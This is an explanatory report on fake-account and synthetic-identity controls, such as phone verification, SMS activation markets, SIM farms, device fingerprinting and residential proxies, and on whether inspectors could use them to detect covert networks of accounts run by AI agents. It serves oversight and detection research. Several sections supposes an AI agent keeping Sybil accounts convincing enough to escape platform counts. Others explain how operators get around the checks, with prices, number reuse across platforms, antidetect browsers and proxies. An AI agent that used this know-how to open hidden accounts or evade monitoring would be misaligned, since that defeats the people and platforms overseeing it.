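# Fake-account and synthetic-identity controls as a way to detect networks of accounts run by AI agents

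## Fake accounts, false identities and the checks platforms run

Online services use fake-account controls to try to stop one party from holding many accounts under different names. A social network, a bank or a seller of AI models may ask a new user for a phone number or an identity document, examine the device used to sign up, and look at how the new account connects to older ones. Services built these checks against spammers, fraud rings and SIM farms (equipment that runs many SIM cards at once, so that one party can use many phone numbers). AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, without a person directing each step. They need accounts to work on the open internet, much as people do, and the same checks might detect an agent that needs many of them.

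Security researchers use the term Sybil accounts for accounts that appear to belong to different people but have a single operator. The operator may be a person, an organisation or an AI agent.

### Why one party can pass for many

The term comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. Brian Zill suggested the name, after a book about a woman with dissociative identity disorder. Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers store files for one another. Such a system protects a file by keeping copies on several machines. If one machine poses as five, all the copies may be on its disk, which leaves the file unprotected.

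His model separates an entity, the actual party at the other end of the connection, from an identity, which is whatever that party presents persistently over the network, such as a cryptographic key. A computer that receives only messages can observe identities but has to guess which entities are behind them. In a Sybil attack, one entity forges several identities.

Without a trusted authority, the computer can test newcomers itself. The test must demand something that one entity could not do for two identities at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass as ρ identities. A server fifty times as powerful as the weakest honest laptop can pass as fifty participants. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If newcomers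 arrive one after another, the attacker can solve one puzzle after another and add identities without limit. Douceur allowed a partial exception for storage, because a challenger can keep asking to see the stored data, but honest participants must then give up most of their disk space to the test.

The other route is to trust identities that existing members vouch for. If a system admits anyone *q* members vouch for, an attacker who gets *q* false identities through the direct test can have them vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest participants are poorly coordinated, even a single weak machine can split them into groups of *q* and present a different identity to each group in turn. With 1,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, it can create 100 identities.

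So the system is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, they all test every identity at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than the system has faulty participants. Douceur judged these conditions unrealistic for large systems.

A social network is a central authority over its own accounts, but it can certify that an account exists without knowing who is behind it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, a later review, notes that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one certificate, and that in practice somebody has to do this by hand or in person, at a cost. Platforms mostly rely on outside institutions instead. A phone check depends on the carrier that issued the number, and a passport check depends on a state. Douceur had already noticed file systems that relied in this way on the allocation of internet addresses,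 and he warned that an unrelated change to the outside mechanism can undo the security built on it. Something similar happened to Google's phone check. *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) found that criminals made heavy use of free internet-telephony numbers.

### Stolen, synthetic and invented identities

An operator with many accounts needs a name for each. A stolen identity belongs to a real person and is used without their consent. Its details match existing records because they are real, but the victim may notice a strange charge. A synthetic identity combines real and invented personal data into someone who doesn't exist. For example, it might pair a child's social security number with a made-up name and a new email address. No single victim sees the whole fraud, and a lender may write off the loss as ordinary bad debt.

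That confusion in the books led the US Federal Reserve to convene twelve fraud experts, whose work became *Defining Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2021). They distinguished primary elements (name, date of birth, social security or passport number), which in combination usually identify one person, from secondary elements such as a postal address, a phone number or a device identifier. Secondary elements can support an identity but cannot establish one by themselves. Their definition also requires a dishonest purpose, so it is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "synthetic identity", which is an assembled identity for a person who does not exist.

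An invented profile consists of a name, a photograph, a job and perhaps a hobby. Many social networks accept this, so the operator doesn't need to steal anything. If a platform asks for more proof of identity, the operator of an invented profile has no official record to produce. A stolen identity has a genuine record behind it, but the face on the record isn't the operator's. The parts of a synthetic identity may contradict one another when someone compares them.

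False identities and Sybil accounts overlap but are not the same. *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019) explains that Facebook's count of fake accounts includes profiles people make for their pets. The pet is not a Facebook user, but nobody is running a network of accounts. Someone could also hold thirty accounts under her real name, without using a false identity.

### One account from sign-up to removal

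An operator trying to open a fortieth account in one morning on a large social network may be blocked before the sign-up page loads. Facebook blocks whole ranges of internet addresses from which it has seen mass registration. As a result, it cannot count exactly how many attempts it has stopped, according to Schultz, then the company's head of analytics. Its parent company, Meta, still puts the number at millions a day in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

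If the page loads, the platform next checks the registration. Automated systems compare the email address, the device and the first few actions with those of accounts that the platform has already removed. The platform removes clear matches within minutes and challenges doubtful ones with a picture puzzle, a code sent to a phone or sometimes a request for a document. Challenges suit doubtful cases because a real person can pass and carry on. The platform can make them harder as its suspicion grows, and the time a user spends on one is a further signal.

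If an operator passes the platform's checks and then leaves the account idle, the platform has little to examine. Facebook's policy is to give an account the benefit of the doubt until it shows signs of malice. Schultz gave sensible reasons for this: a teenager who sends a flood of messages can look like a spammer, and a pensioner who has just come online may behave very oddly. But the policy also helps operators who can wait, because they can use aged accounts, which are registered long before use so that they look established.

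An account's activity gives the platform more evidence, because sending friend requests, joining groups and posting all tie it to other accounts. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that Facebook built for accounts that had passed its earlier checks. MIT Technology Review reported that it separates fake from real users by their patterns of connection, which are harder for an operator to fake than a profile page. Other methods start from known genuine accounts and follow random walks along friendship links. Users also report accounts at this stage.

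*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes abuse detection as a continuing cycle in which automated flags go to human reviewers, users appeal, and auditors test the system for bias and drift. Language models now assist at every step, for example by summarising evidence for a reviewer. Removing an account does not stop its operator from opening another, but the platform will recognise the old account's address or device if the operator reuses it.

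LinkedIn has published figures for the fake accounts it caught at each of these stages. In the second half of 2021, Make Tech Easier reported, LinkedIn stopped 11.9 million fake accounts at registration (about 72%), restricted 4.4 million more before any member had complained (27%), and restricted 127,000 after a complaint (under 1%). The figures are old, and they cover only the fakes that LinkedIn found. A crude attack can also greatly inflate the number stopped at registration. Schultz described a spammer who tries to create a million accounts from one address, all of which count as removals even though no user ever encountered them. A careful operator's two hundred accounts would barely change such totals, whether or not they were caught.

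### Raising the price, and living with errors

Douceur's result implies that an operator with more resources than an ordinary user can always pass as more than one user. This gives platforms one reason to increase the resources each extra account requires instead of trying to make fakes impossible. His point about simultaneous testing also suggests which requirements will keep limiting an operator who adds accounts. The resources used to solve a puzzle for one account can be reused for the next, whereas a phone number stays at least partly used up if the platform remembers it. Google limits how many accounts each number can create, according to its help page *Take steps to gain access to certain services*.

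A platform can also make extra accounts less valuable. In 2026 Google began giving some new accounts 5 gigabytes of free storage instead of 15 unless the user links a phone number, so that, in its words, "storage is added only once per person". Engadget's *New Google accounts may only get 5GB free storage* suggests that the high price of memory may be an unstated motive, and Google may have had both reasons.

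The other reason is the people whom a strict check would catch by mistake. A false positive is a genuine user whom the check flags as fake, and a false negative is a fake that it lets through. For any given check, a stricter threshold buys fewer of the second with more of the first. Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, a 2020 study from Facebook, explain that outright disabling becomes unworkable when false positives are numerous in absolute terms, even if they are a small share. The scale is easy to underestimate. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) the company put its wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users posted in a quarter. At 100 billion items, 0.1% would be 100 million mistakes. (These are posts and not accounts, and a bug more than doubled the false positives for a brief part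 of the following quarter.)

The base rate is the share of all cases examined that are of the kind a test is meant to find. For fake accounts, Facebook calls this prevalence, and Xu and colleagues estimated it at 5% of monthly active users for late 2020. When the base rate is low, even a quite accurate test can flag mostly innocent cases.

False negatives are the hardest of these to measure. Facebook reported in 2019 that it had found over 99% of the fake accounts it removed before anyone complained about them, but that percentage covers only removed accounts, so it leaves out fakes that nobody noticed. The prevalence estimate is meant to include such accounts, but it presumably depends on someone recognising a fake on inspection. If an AI agent kept its accounts convincing enough, they could be missing from both figures.

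### Why an inspector might want account records

Suppose a law or treaty allowed developers to build narrow AI tools, such as those for reading medical scans or routing lorries, but banned general-purpose agents. Inspectors could visit declared data centres and read declared code. A covert agent project, meaning an organisation's undeclared development or use of a general-purpose AI agent, would keep its work away from those sites and out of that code. Its accounts on other companies' services would be harder to hide, because those companies hold the sign-up details, payment records and logs.

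Such a project could use a large number of accounts for several reasons. Services limit what one account may do and refuse some customers altogether, so more accounts mean more access. Using several payers for paid services would avoid linking all the project's activities through a single one. Marketplaces and code-sharing sites give more trust to accounts with a history, which takes time to build, so established accounts are useful to have in reserve. Separating activities across accounts also limits the loss if one activity is discovered. But the project might not use many accounts. If it worked inside its own network or through its staff's real accounts, fraud controls would find very little.

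The closest documented case involves a different kind of undeclared AI work. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its AI model, Claude. The companies allegedly wanted the exchanges for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual on any one account. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns through what the accounts had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchrony, and metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was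 training.

This is encouraging for an inspector, but outsiders have not seen the underlying records, and Anthropic competes with the three companies and argues in the same post for export controls against China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. However, Just Security noted that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek employees to a US House committee.

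### Three separate questions

Anyone searching such records for a covert agent has to ask separately whether the accounts share an operator, whether their activity is automated, and whether a general-purpose AI agent is directing it.

Fraud controls exist mainly to determine whether accounts share an operator, using the payments, addresses, devices and links they have in common. But that operator may be an intermediary, and finding it may not identify the party behind the requests. In the distillation case, commercial resellers ran many of the accounts and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

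Automation shows in timing, volume and repetition, and a simple script can produce all three. A very large network can also operate without automation. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts in 2025 that it associated with scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, where people do much of the typing. Conversely, if someone lets an AI assistant manage her only account, the activity is automated and an agent decides what the account does, but there are no Sybil accounts.

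In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent built on a language model as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. They note that rule-based automation can also work in a loop, but that the newer agents are more general. A language model that only writes posts, while a person or a timetable determines where they go, does not meet the definition. Platforms see an account's actions but not the planning behind them. They could look for accounts that adapt to obstacles a script could not handle, which would distinguish agents from scripts but not from ordinary users, who also adapt.

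## Phone numbers and SIM cards

Most online services ask new users for a phone number and send it a code. A phone number usually costs more to obtain than an email address, but how much the check slows down an operator with many accounts depends on where the numbers come from. Researchers now have a year of daily prices to help estimate this effect.

### From the number to the code

When a user enters a number, the platform looks up its carrier and line type. Twilio, a company that sends texts for other businesses, says in its guide *Account Security Best Practices* that a lookup can show whether the number is a mobile, landline or internet-telephony number, and whether the subscriber has a contract or pays as they go. Twilio gives Yahoo as an example of a service that refuses internet-telephony numbers.

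The platform then checks the number against its own records. If the number already has several accounts, or once belonged to an account the platform removed, the platform can refuse it or set a further challenge. Some platforms also compare the number's country with the country the user seems to be connecting from. The two often match even when the user is somewhere else. *SMS PVA*, a report by Dong, Flores and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, found that people who rent numbers commonly disguise their location as well.

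If the number passes, the platform sends a code, and the user types it back. A correct code shows that whoever is signing up could read a message sent to that number at that moment. It doesn't show that they own the number, that they will still have it later, or that they are human.

Finally, the platform stores the number with the account. This links the account to any other that uses the same number, and lets the platform send a second code later if the account starts to behave oddly. The second code may be harder for abusers to pass than the first. In *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, the slides for their 2014 study of Google accounts, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues reported that abusers had access to a number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users.

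### Internet numbers and consumer SIMs

Business messaging providers sell companies virtual phone numbers in bulk for texting customers. These numbers need no SIM card of their own. Anton Dek, a researcher at the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, says in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* that they are cheap but often carry metadata identifying the provider. Many platforms now block them. A number on a physical SIM from a conventional carrier, or on an eSIM (the electronic equivalent), is much harder to tell from an ordinary customer's.

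Blocking a messaging provider also harms fewer legitimate users. Thomas and colleagues estimated the share of legitimate users at each of the carriers that abusers used most. It was 41% at Bandwidth.com, an American supplier of internet-telephony numbers, and 91% to 99% at the next seven carriers, in India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Even at Bandwidth.com, a complete block would have turned away about two legitimate users for every three abusive ones. At a carrier with 98% legitimate users, a block would have turned away 49 legitimate users for every abusive one.

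Treating all phone numbers alike left Google's account verification open to abuse. Over ten months, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from black-market sellers and examined a random sample of 300,000 others that Google had disabled for abuse. Of the disabled accounts, 24% had used internet-telephony numbers. At one point, sellers combined free services to get 25 verified accounts from solving a single picture puzzle. Google has since closed that route.

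The market price of a verified account fell by 30–40% while this lasted. At the low end, a thousand accounts cost $85, while a thousand SIM cards cost $140 to $420, so those sellers can't have been buying a new SIM for every account.

Google then blocked the numbers that people could get by solving a puzzle. It also limited other known internet numbers, and numbers from some Indian and Indonesian carriers, to one account each. Prices returned to their earlier level. When Thomas and colleagues bought another 2,478 accounts that April, only 12% used Bandwidth.com numbers, down from 80%. But some sellers had found internet-number services that the researchers had not seen before, and were registering as many accounts on each number as Google allowed.

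Other services seem to have been slower to act on this. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) is a study of disposable numbers, which public websites offer to people who don't want to use their own. Nearly 80% of the messages that its researchers collected contained a one-time code. Google, Facebook, banks and governments were all still sending codes to these numbers. Messages connected with creating fake accounts had risen from thousands a year, in the last measurement in 2018, to millions. The researchers found no effective protection in use and left the design of a good blocklist to future work. (A platform that sends a code may still reject or remove the account afterwards, so these figures don't show how many accounts survived.)

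### How one SIM serves hundreds of platforms

An SMS activation service sells one-time use of a phone number for receiving a platform's verification code. The customer never holds the SIM and sees only the code.

Dong and colleagues report that these services first got their numbers from ordinary people, who sold codes from their own phones for a small fee, and that sellers moved to SIM banks in the 2010s. A SIM bank is a box that holds between 20 and 300 cards and connects to a computer, and many of them together make a SIM farm. SIM farms cost money to buy and run, and in countries such as Singapore a buyer needs proof of identity for even one SIM.

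From around 2018, Dong and colleagues began to see sellers using other people's phones, which is cheaper because the seller pays for neither the phone nor the SIM. They traced one activation service to malware on thousands of Android phones, some of which were already infected when their owners bought them. The malware forwards only texts from particular platforms, so the owner has little reason to notice. These numbers are the worst kind for a platform to deal with because they belong to real subscribers who use them every day. They won't appear on a list of internet-telephony numbers, and blocking them would harm the phones' owners.

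All these sources benefit because each platform keeps its own records. Once a number has received a code from Facebook, the activation service stops offering it for Facebook but can go on selling it for other platforms. Tinder can't detect the Facebook account unless someone shares that information. Phone checks depend on numbers being scarce, but a number that can be reused this way is scarce only within each platform. Dek says that one SIM can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the price of the card from services in high demand, such as Facebook and Telegram, and sales for the remaining platforms are profit. If a SIM costs $5 and its owner sells it for 200 platforms, the card costs 2.5 cents per sale.

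### What a verification costs

The best price data come from Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in *Science*. They built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which records the daily price of an SMS verification for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. They identified seventeen vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. Four vendors at a time supply the prices, and others wait in reserve. (The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* has five vendors and 198 regions, probably because it describes a different version.)

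A script collects each vendor's advertised price and the number of verifications it lists in stock, and the average price gives more weight to vendors with larger stocks. The team preferred vendors that publish both figures and kept some suspected resellers as backups. The data do not include how many verifications anyone bought, and a vendor could exaggerate its supply.

Between 25 July 2024 and 27 July 2025, the average verification cost $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. That seems plausible, but Japan and Australia have both, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributes. A country considering identity checks on SIM buyers would want to know how much the checks alone raise the price.

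Prices also vary between platforms. Verifications for Meta, Grindr and Shopify were among the cheapest, at a global average of $0.08 each. X and Instagram averaged $0.10, TikTok and LinkedIn $0.11, and Amazon $0.12, while Telegram averaged $0.89 and WhatsApp $1.02. Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* reports a wider gap for American numbers, at about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X.

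Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, told Reuters that messaging apps may vet numbers more strictly, and called X "quite lax" by comparison. But demand could also explain the price differences. A low price may mean that a platform's checks are weak, that few people want accounts there, or that buyers can use accounts from any country and so choose the cheapest. WhatsApp and Instagram prices differ tenfold even though the same company owns both.

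The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index also lists services that an AI agent might need among those with verifications for sale, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Google Firebase (a platform for building apps). Phone verification alone would therefore cost a covert agent project little, at least on services that require no other checks.

### Whether the purchases worked

The researchers also tested the market by trying to verify American Facebook accounts. Verification succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. Dek attributes much of the gap to the use of virtual rather than physical SIMs.

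An operator who wanted 1,000 verified accounts would need roughly 4,800 attempts at the first rate and 1,100 at the second. The platform can also learn something about the operator from each failed attempt. According to Dek, some platforms ban the internet address behind a failed registration. The listed price therefore understates what a poor number costs. It also doesn't account for how long the account lasts, and the price per surviving account would be higher still.

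Roozenbeek told Reuters that with at least one service "we succeeded every time we tried". Samuel Woolley of the University of Pittsburgh, who reviewed the paper, considered the method sound. One of the four vendors objected to the term "gray market". It told Reuters that it operates legally and that its customers include software testers, marketers and people who want to protect their personal data. Some customers surely fit that description, so a rented number is suspicious but doesn't prove that an account is a Sybil.

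### Prices before elections

The Cambridge team looked for signs of political campaigns in verification prices for eight large platforms during the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. The average price rose 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The team found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, which reveal the country of origin. Anyone posing as a local voter needs a local number, so demand concentrates on that country's numbers. By contrast, a Facebook account from Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it comes from.

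The price rise fits the pattern, but alone it doesn't show who is buying. Legitimate campaigns also get busier before a vote, and prices would also rise if a platform tightened its checks then. Price rises are probably an even weaker signal for an inspector looking for AI agents. An agent that needs accounts to rent computing or collect data has no particular reason to want numbers from one country, and if it bought them across many countries, its purchases wouldn't stand out from ordinary trade.

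### What police have seized

In September 2025 the U.S. Secret Service (2025) announced that it had dismantled a network of more than 300 SIM servers and 100,000 SIM cards at several sites around New York. Investigators found the equipment while following up threats against senior American officials. The agency said it could also be used to disable mobile phone towers or to communicate in secret. The case shows how large a SIM farm can become in a country with ordinary policing, but the announcement doesn't mention fake accounts, so it is not evidence that this farm was verifying them.

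Operation SIMCARTEL, supported by the EU's police agency, Europol, targeted a service that supplied phone numbers for fake accounts. On 10 October, police in Latvia seized 1,200 SIM boxes holding 40,000 cards, along with five servers and two websites. According to the State Police of Latvia's *International operation “SIMcartel”*, the service offered numbers from more than 80 countries for use on more than 160 online services, and its customers created about 50 million accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network Busted by Europol* reports that officers also found hundreds of thousands of other SIM cards.

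Those extra cards help explain the total. If each number opened one account on each of 160 services, the 40,000 cards in the boxes would yield only 6.4 million accounts, and 50 million accounts would take over 300,000 numbers. The operators may well have kept replacing used cards, although some platforms also allow several accounts per number.

Latvian and Austrian police had identified around 3,200 victims of fraud, with losses of nearly €5 million. Most of the 50 million accounts are not linked to a known victim, and nobody has publicly explained what they were for. Many could have been used for spam or to inflate follower counts. A network of accounts run by AI agents could also have bought its numbers there, and the counts of SIM cards and accounts would not reveal it.

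It is hard to say whether the raids made verifications scarcer. The two websites were not among the four vendors that Reuters named as sources for the index, and the published price analysis ended more than two months before the raids.

### Bans and registration rules

Britain has chosen to ban SIM farms. Before the ban, fraudsters could buy them cheaply on popular online marketplaces with little or no identity checking, according to the Home Office's *Government Response to the Consultation Preventing the use of SIM farms*. The new offence covers possessing or supplying a SIM farm without a legitimate reason. The UK government says the fine is unlimited in England and Wales and capped at £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi-card SIM farms again* reported that the ban would apply to devices that can manage five or more SIM cards at once.

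The ban has not yet had time to change the market. The bill became law with Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. Cambridge's announcement of the index said the UK had passed the law in April 2025, when the bill was still before Parliament. Ministers had planned for the ban to start six months after Royal Assent, in late October 2026. The Home Office published guidance for police and the public in July. The British average of $0.10 therefore predates the ban and is useful mainly for later comparison.

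Outsiders may have to measure the effect. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the government's impact assessments, rated the monitoring plan for this measure and three others "very weak" in its *Crime and Policing Bill opinion* (2025). The committee asked for specific metrics of success and a clear timetable. Daily prices from the index could fill part of that gap.

The ban may have a limited effect on fake accounts and do more against scam texts. The British government argued for it mostly as a way to stop scam texts and calls, and the offence concerns devices in the UK. The boxes in Latvia held cards from many countries, so a SIM farm can supply a country's numbers from abroad.

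A 2025 Russian law banned people from registering accounts for third parties, and by September vendors had suspended verifications on Russian numbers, according to the University of Cambridge. Vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. This looks like a real fall in the advertised supply of Russian numbers. But the average Russian price of $0.08 comes from the year before the suspension, so it cannot show how prices changed afterwards.

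Later changes in Russia make the effect of the law difficult to isolate. In late October 2025, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025) relayed a claim from a single telecom-market source that the authorities had told carriers to block sign-up codes from Telegram and WhatsApp. The IT publication that first reported the claim tried three SIM cards, and two still received Telegram's message. SMS-Activate, one of the index's four vendors, closed in late December, according to *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026), a rival seller's blog post that does not establish a cause. If the index replaced SMS-Activate with another vendor, its average price could change even if no seller changed a price.

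Russia's rules on who may buy a SIM have a mixed record. Since January 2025, foreign nationals have needed a passport and a biometric check to get one, according to HSE University's *SIM cards* page for students. The rule was in force for half of the index's study year, but Russian verifications were still the cheapest among the five countries that Cambridge highlighted. The rule doesn't apply to Russians, who presumably hold most Russian SIMs. Red Hot Cyber's *Anonymity for Sale* (December 2025) described a survey of Moscow's electronics markets, which found that tougher registration had not much weakened the dealers in anonymous numbers.

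### The records a network leaves

A platform sees every phone number its users provide, so it can directly link accounts in an agent-run network that reuses numbers. Reuse used to be common, as fewer than 30% of the numbers behind the abusive Google accounts were unique. But a new number costs only ten or twenty cents, so a careful operator has little reason to reuse one.

The platform may still notice neighbouring numbers. Carriers receive numbers in blocks, so someone who buys SIM cards in bulk is likely to get many from the same block. Forty sign-ups in one morning from a range of a thousand numbers would look odd at most services. However, an activation service may sell neighbouring numbers to unrelated customers. The platform would then have found a shared supplier rather than a shared operator, much as commercial resellers stood between the laboratories and their accounts in the distillation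 case. The platform also cannot tell from a verification code whether a person, a script or an AI agent entered it.

Companies that deliver verification codes for many platforms could see more of a number's activity than a single platform can. A number that receives codes from sixty services in a month and no other messages is probably not anyone's personal number. But a delivery company sees only its own clients' messages, and privacy law may restrict what it can do with them.

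The carrier can see all the texts that reach its SIM, and roughly where the SIM is. Several thousand cards that never leave one building would stand out if the carrier looked. Depending on the country, the carrier may also have the buyer's name, identity document and payment. But the name may lead to the wrong person. If the phone is infected, the registered subscriber is a victim. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the numbers in the SIMCARTEL case were registered to people from over 80 countries. Presumably, most of them weren't the ones opening accounts.

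The activation service has the most useful records, if it keeps them. It has to know which customer asked for which number, for which platform and when, and it handles the payment. Those records could connect one customer's accounts across hundreds of platforms that don't share data. Police in Latvia took control of one entire service, including its servers, and their estimate of 50 million accounts suggests they had some record of its business. An inspector would find this hard to repeat because many vendors are in places with little legal oversight, and customers can pay under false names.

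A well-funded project could avoid activation services by running its own SIM farm or phone farm (a set of phones under central control). Dek says that state-level actors are hard to see in the market because they often use their own closed systems, though he suspects that they still give some work to smaller sellers. A state hiding the project could also tell its carriers not to cooperate. An inspector would then have to rely on foreign platforms to learn which numbers appeared and when.

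## Device, browser and network fingerprints

An operator who uses a new phone number for every account still needs a device and a network connection to open each one, and platforms record both. A device fingerprint is a combination of hardware, software and browser attributes that a site uses to recognise a device. A site can take a fingerprint without any action from the user, so it can do this at every visit, whereas a phone check usually happens once.

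### What a site collects

Before a page appears, the browser sends the site a list of the encryption methods it supports, so that the two can set up an encrypted connection. These lists differ between programs. The browser's request for the page includes a User-Agent string, which gives the browser's name and version and the operating system. Once the page has loaded, a script can read the screen size, time zone, installed fonts, number of processor cores and much else. It can also record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

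Sites use this information to look for a device they have already seen under another account. They also look for attributes that contradict each other, such as a browser that supposedly runs on an iPhone but reports a screen size that no iPhone has.

### Bits of identifying information

The rarer an attribute's value, the more it helps a site recognise a device. If a share *p* of all devices show the value, it carries −log2(*p*) bits of identifying information. A value found on half of all devices carries 1 bit, and a value found on one device in eight carries 3. Each further bit halves the number of devices that could match. The EFF (Electronic Frontier Foundation), an American digital-rights group, once estimated that the average User-Agent string carried about 10.5 bits, so roughly one in 1,500 other users had the same one.

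In *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Peter Eckersley measured whole browser fingerprints at a test site run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. On average across his sample, the time zone carried 3.04 bits of identifying information and the screen resolution 4.83, according to Mozilla's copy of a table from the paper. A typical time zone therefore narrowed the search to about one browser in 8, and a typical screen resolution to about one in 28. If the two were independent, together they would carry 7.87 bits and narrow the search to about one browser in 234.

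Attributes usually overlap, though. The fonts on a computer depend partly on its operating system, for example, which the User-Agent string already reveals. The eight attributes in the table add up to almost 56 bits, but Eckersley put the whole fingerprint at a minimum of 18.1 bits, or about one browser in 286,777. (His sample also limited what he could measure, because a million visits cannot show more than about 20 bits.)

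In that sample, 83.6% of browsers had a fingerprint that no other browser shared. Among those with Flash or Java, plugins that browsers have since dropped, the figure was 94.2%. Eight years later, *Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) found that only about a third of some two million fingerprints from a French website were unique. The decline of plugins explains part of the difference. Eckersley's sample also came from visitors to a site about privacy, who probably weren't typical.

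Both percentages are now out of date, but a large platform still has to allow for unrelated browsers sharing a fingerprint by chance. A fingerprint found in one of every 286,777 browsers would appear about 10,000 times among three billion.

How much a fingerprint match proves depends on how many matches chance would produce. Suppose a service gets 10,000 new accounts one morning, and forty have the same fingerprint. If one device in 100,000 has that fingerprint, chance would produce 0.1 matching accounts on average, so the forty almost certainly have a common source. If the fingerprint belongs to a popular phone with factory settings and one device in 200 has it, chance alone would produce fifty on average. Platforms therefore give more weight to matches on rare fingerprints when they group accounts by shared devices.

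### Disguised devices

An operator can try to make one computer look like many by using an antidetect browser, a modified version of an ordinary browser that presents a different fingerprint for each profile. The security company Group-IB notes that marketing agencies, journalists and security researchers also use these browsers, often to keep several social media accounts separate.

On 20 October 2026, Check Point Research, part of a security company, published a report on how antidetect browsers hide their users and help individual operators. Ruslan Rashitkhanov, a media-security specialist at Kutafin University in Moscow, summarised it in Moskva News Agency's *AI agents can register accounts in people's names without their consent*. He said the report describes operators who combine these browsers with proxy services and AI automation to manage accounts in bulk, including for financial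 fraud. He added that software that can fill in a registration form can't necessarily pass a service's other checks. He gave no figures for how many of the accounts survived.

Real devices come in a limited number of configurations, so software that disguises a device by inventing attributes tends to produce combinations that no manufacturer sells. Sites look for these contradictions. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how often existing detectors catch them. The researchers bought visits to a test site from twenty sellers of supposedly realistic web traffic, and recorded 507,080 requests in late 2023. Nobody else knew the addresses of the test pages, so the researchers could be sure that every recorded visit came from a seller.

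Two commercial detectors were running on the site. DataDome, which advertised 99% accuracy, caught 55% of the requests, and BotD, which advertised 99.5%, caught 47%. Some of the gap exists because the figures measure different things, as the researchers had bought traffic from sellers who promised it would pass as human. DataDome missed under 3% of one seller's requests and 97% of another's.

Venugopalan and colleagues then wrote rules that flag unlikely pairs of attributes, or attributes that change between visits when they shouldn't. The rules caught nearly half of what each detector had missed.

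With the rules added, DataDome would have caught about 77% of the requests and BotD about 71%. The rules also flagged about 3% of real users, or more than 31,000 per million, so a platform would do better to respond to a contradiction with a further challenge than with a ban. A bot that opens and uses an account gives a site more behaviour to examine than these bots did, since they only loaded pages to inflate advertising figures.

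### What an address reveals

Every visit comes from an internet address, and anyone can look up which network the address belongs to. An address in a data centre suggests automated software, because people mostly connect from homes, offices and phones. In the 2023 test, 83% of the purchased requests came from networks on public block lists, while only 16% came from addresses on lists of individual bad addresses.

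Blocking whole networks would therefore stop more bots, but it would also block people whose employer or privacy service routes their traffic through a data centre. Venugopalan and colleagues suspect that this is why detectors don't block whole networks.

A residential proxy routes a customer's traffic through a household's internet connection, so the traffic appears to come from an ordinary home IP address. Unrelated customers use the same pool of households, and members of those households may have accounts too. Two accounts that share an IP address may therefore have only a proxy supplier in common, just as accounts with neighbouring phone numbers may share only an activation service.

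Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, studied the IP addresses of six AI agents. They sent the agents, along with older automation tools, to test sites in January and February 2026 and analysed 1,383 visits. One agent that ran in its maker's cloud used a single network, and a reputation service labelled 88% of its addresses as data-centre addresses. Two other cloud agents used 34 and 35 networks, and the service labelled only 1% to 2% of their addresses as data-centre addresses, because their makers use residential proxies. Agents on the researchers' own computers used the university's connection, and none of their addresses looked suspicious.

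A classifier identified the right tool 60% of the time using the address alone, 45% using the encryption message alone, and 81% using both. Nearly all the remaining errors were mix-ups between tools running on the researchers' own machines.

### Attestation

A browser reports its own attributes, so an operator who controls the browser can change them. Attestation is harder to falsify. It is a cryptographic statement from a device's hardware or maker that the device and its software are genuine. Apple's App Attest and Google's Play Integrity provide it for phone apps.

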